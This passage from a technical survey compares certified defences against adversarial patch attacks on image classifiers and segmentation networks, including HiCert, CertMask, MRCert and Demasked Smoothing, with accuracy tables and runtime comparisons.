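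| 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% |

At a threshold of 1, HiCert raises an alert on every picture and its certificates become trivial. Its 82.0% at a threshold of 0.8 therefore doesn't make it a stronger defence than PatchCleanser, which returns the right label for 62.1% of pictures under attack and rejects none. HiCert's clean accuracy also can't be compared with PatchCURE's in detection mode, because HiCert's figure includes correct labels that come with an alert.

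HiCert's higher thresholds do make answers given without an alert more trustworthy. At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier is right on 97.5% of the clean pictures that trigger no alert, compared with 91.3% for one-mask detection. HiCert can also certify pictures that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack. One-mask detection could certify none of these in the ImageNet test, so an attacker might have been able to use a patch to prevent an alert that the unaltered picture would have triggered.

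### One round of masks

CertMask aims to recover the correct label with a single round of masking. It places the masks so that several of them, six in the main experiments, hide the patch wherever it is. If the network predicts the same label for every masked version, the defence returns that label. If the predictions differ and one class is predicted exactly six times, it returns that class, assuming those predictions came from the masks that hid the patch. Otherwise it returns the most common label.

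For a 2% patch on ImageNet, *CertMask* reports a clean accuracy of 84.5% and a certified accuracy of 75.5% with a vision transformer, 13.4 points above PatchCleanser. Its masks are 48 pixels wide, so each hides 4.6% of the image, and the classifier never has to classify an image with two masks.

The paper's four theorems cover where to place the masks and how many the defender needs, but none shows that the voting rule returns the right label, and an attacker could exploit the rule. Suppose six masks hide the patch and give "cat". If the patch makes six other versions come out as "fox" and the rest as "dog", two classes have exactly six votes. If the patch instead fails to change the label under a seventh mask that doesn't hide it, "cat" has seven votes, no class has exactly six, and the defence returns "dog". PatchCleanser uses a second round to settle such cases.

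Correct labels under every single mask would prove that a patch can be detected. CertMask's 75.5% is also close to transformers' detection results, such as 74.3% in PatchCURE's tests and 74.6% for ViP. Until someone proves that the voting rule works, it is safer to read CertMask's certified figures as evidence about detection than as guarantees of the right label.

Whether CertMask needs less computation than PatchCleanser also depends on the setting. CertMask's running time grows in proportion to the number of masks, while PatchCleanser's worst case grows with the square of that number. But masks only 16 pixels wider than the patch have to lie close together, so covering every position six times takes 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks by the paper's formula. PatchCleanser with 36 masks needs 36 runs for a picture on which all the labels agree, and 666 if it tries every combination.

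### Pictures that may already carry a patch

MRCert, by Zhou and colleagues, can also certify pictures that may already carry a patch, which PatchCleanser and PatchCURE cannot do.

PatchCleanser's check could be run on an incoming picture, with the classifier's own prediction in place of the true label. The picture would pass if every pair of masks gave the same label as no mask. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the original picture had a certificate, this check can never certify a patched version that fools the classifier. For example, if a patch makes the classifier label a cat "dog", the mask that hides the patch changes the label back to "cat", so the check fails even though PatchCleanser would have returned "cat".

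A certificate for the patched picture also has to cover more possibilities. It must hold for every picture that one further patch could produce, and such a picture may differ from the original in two places. MRCert therefore uses more masks and treats the picture differently depending on what they reveal:

- If no pair of masks changes the label, it returns the label of the unmasked picture. It issues a certificate if no three masks change the label either.
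- If that fails, it looks for one mask whose label stays the same whichever two masks it adds, and returns that label. It issues a certificate if there is a mask whose label survives any three more.
- If that fails too, it assumes there are two patches and looks for a pair of masks whose label survives any two more. Here it returns a label without a certificate.

If none of these searches succeeds, MRCert returns the original prediction. If a clean test picture gets the correct label under every combination of four masks, any version of it with one patch is guaranteed to receive both the right label and a certificate. Zhou and colleagues call this round-trip certification and take the idea from earlier work on segmentation. When the system is in use, a certificate means that the label is the one the defence would give the unpatched picture. That label may still be wrong, and the certificate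 assumes that the picture contains at most one patch.

These are results on clean ImageNet pictures. VOT is a recent voting defence.

| Defence | Patch in pixels | Clean | Certified | Round-trip certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCert | 16×16 | 81.3% | 57.8% | 38.7% |
| PatchCURE | 16×16 | 81.6% | 63.5% | Impossible |
| VOT | 16×16 | 71.4% | 50.9% | 30.5% |
| MRCert | 32×32 | 81.3% | 39.5% | 15.6% |
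| PatchCURE | 32×32 | 81.4% | 53.4% | Impossible |
| VOT | 32×32 | 71.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% |

The extra guarantee reduces the share of images that can be certified more as the patch grows, because four masks can hide a large part of the picture. With 32-pixel patches, the share MRCert certifies in the ordinary sense is 14 percentage points lower than PatchCURE's. But when Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 pictures with patches of that size, the undefended classifier's accuracy fell to zero, while MRCert still correctly labelled and certified 24.8% of them.

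Certifying the ImageNet test set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per picture. Zhou and colleagues report 38 to 40 hours for PatchCleanser. BagCert, which has small receptive fields and runs once per picture, took about seven minutes, though on different hardware and with much lower accuracy.

### A guarantee for every pixel

Some classifiers give a picture several labels, such as "car", "bicycle" and "person". A patch can remove one label and leave the others, so one certificate for the whole picture is not enough. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to such classifiers. Segmentation needs a separate certificate for each pixel, because each pixel has its own label.

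Double masking doesn't carry over directly to segmentation, since the pixels under a mask also need labels. *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* solves this with Demasked Smoothing, which hides most of the picture, reconstructs the missing parts with a second network, and gives the result to an ordinary segmentation network. It repeats this with different parts visible and takes a vote on each pixel's label.

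For recovery, the method divides the picture into columns as wide as the patch and assigns them in turn to five versions, so that each column is visible in exactly one. A patch can overlap at most two neighbouring columns, so it can corrupt at most two versions. If all five agree on a pixel's label in the clean picture, at least three still agree after an attack, and the majority label does not change. In general, if a patch can affect T versions, the method needs at least 2T + 1. The segmentation network's receptive field does not affect this guarantee, because a version that hides the patch contains none of its pixels.

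The researchers compared several ways of dividing the picture on ADE20K, using a transformer called BEiT-B and a patch covering 0.5% of the image:

| Visible parts | Versions | Versions a patch can affect | Pixels both correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columns | 5 | 2 | 46.2% |
| Rows | 5 | 2 | 31.7% |
| Blocks, arranged in pairs | 7 | 3 | 38.6% |
| Blocks, spread evenly | 9 | 4 | 34.4% |

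The count is the same for columns and rows, so the 14.5-point gap between them comes from the photographs. Most of the photographs have a horizon, so a full-height column usually includes some sky, buildings and ground, and the second network can reconstruct the rest from these, whereas a row may contain only sky.

Ordinary quality falls far more than it does for classification. Even with no attack, the standard score for overlap with the correct labels, averaged over classes, drops from 53.1% to 24.9%, because the network works from pictures that are four-fifths reconstructed. Large, easy areas also account for much of the 46.2%. For classes that typically fill more than a fifth of the picture, such as sky and road, the average share of pixels certified is 41.3%, compared with 13.0% over all 150 classes. Small objects are hard to certify with any network, because a patch may cover the object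 completely.

Detection again reduces output quality less than recovery does, because the output stays exactly as the original network produced it. A separate map marks the pixels where hiding any one strip leaves the label unchanged. As in PatchCleanser, each strip's width is the patch's width plus the strips' spacing, minus 1. Against a patch covering 1% of the picture, twice the area used in the recovery test, the defence certified 63.6% of pixels in this weaker sense. It raised false alerts on 20.0% of the pixels that the network had labelled correctly. On five graphics cards, certifying 2,000 pictures took about 2 hours for detection, which uses more masks, and 1.2 hours for recovery.
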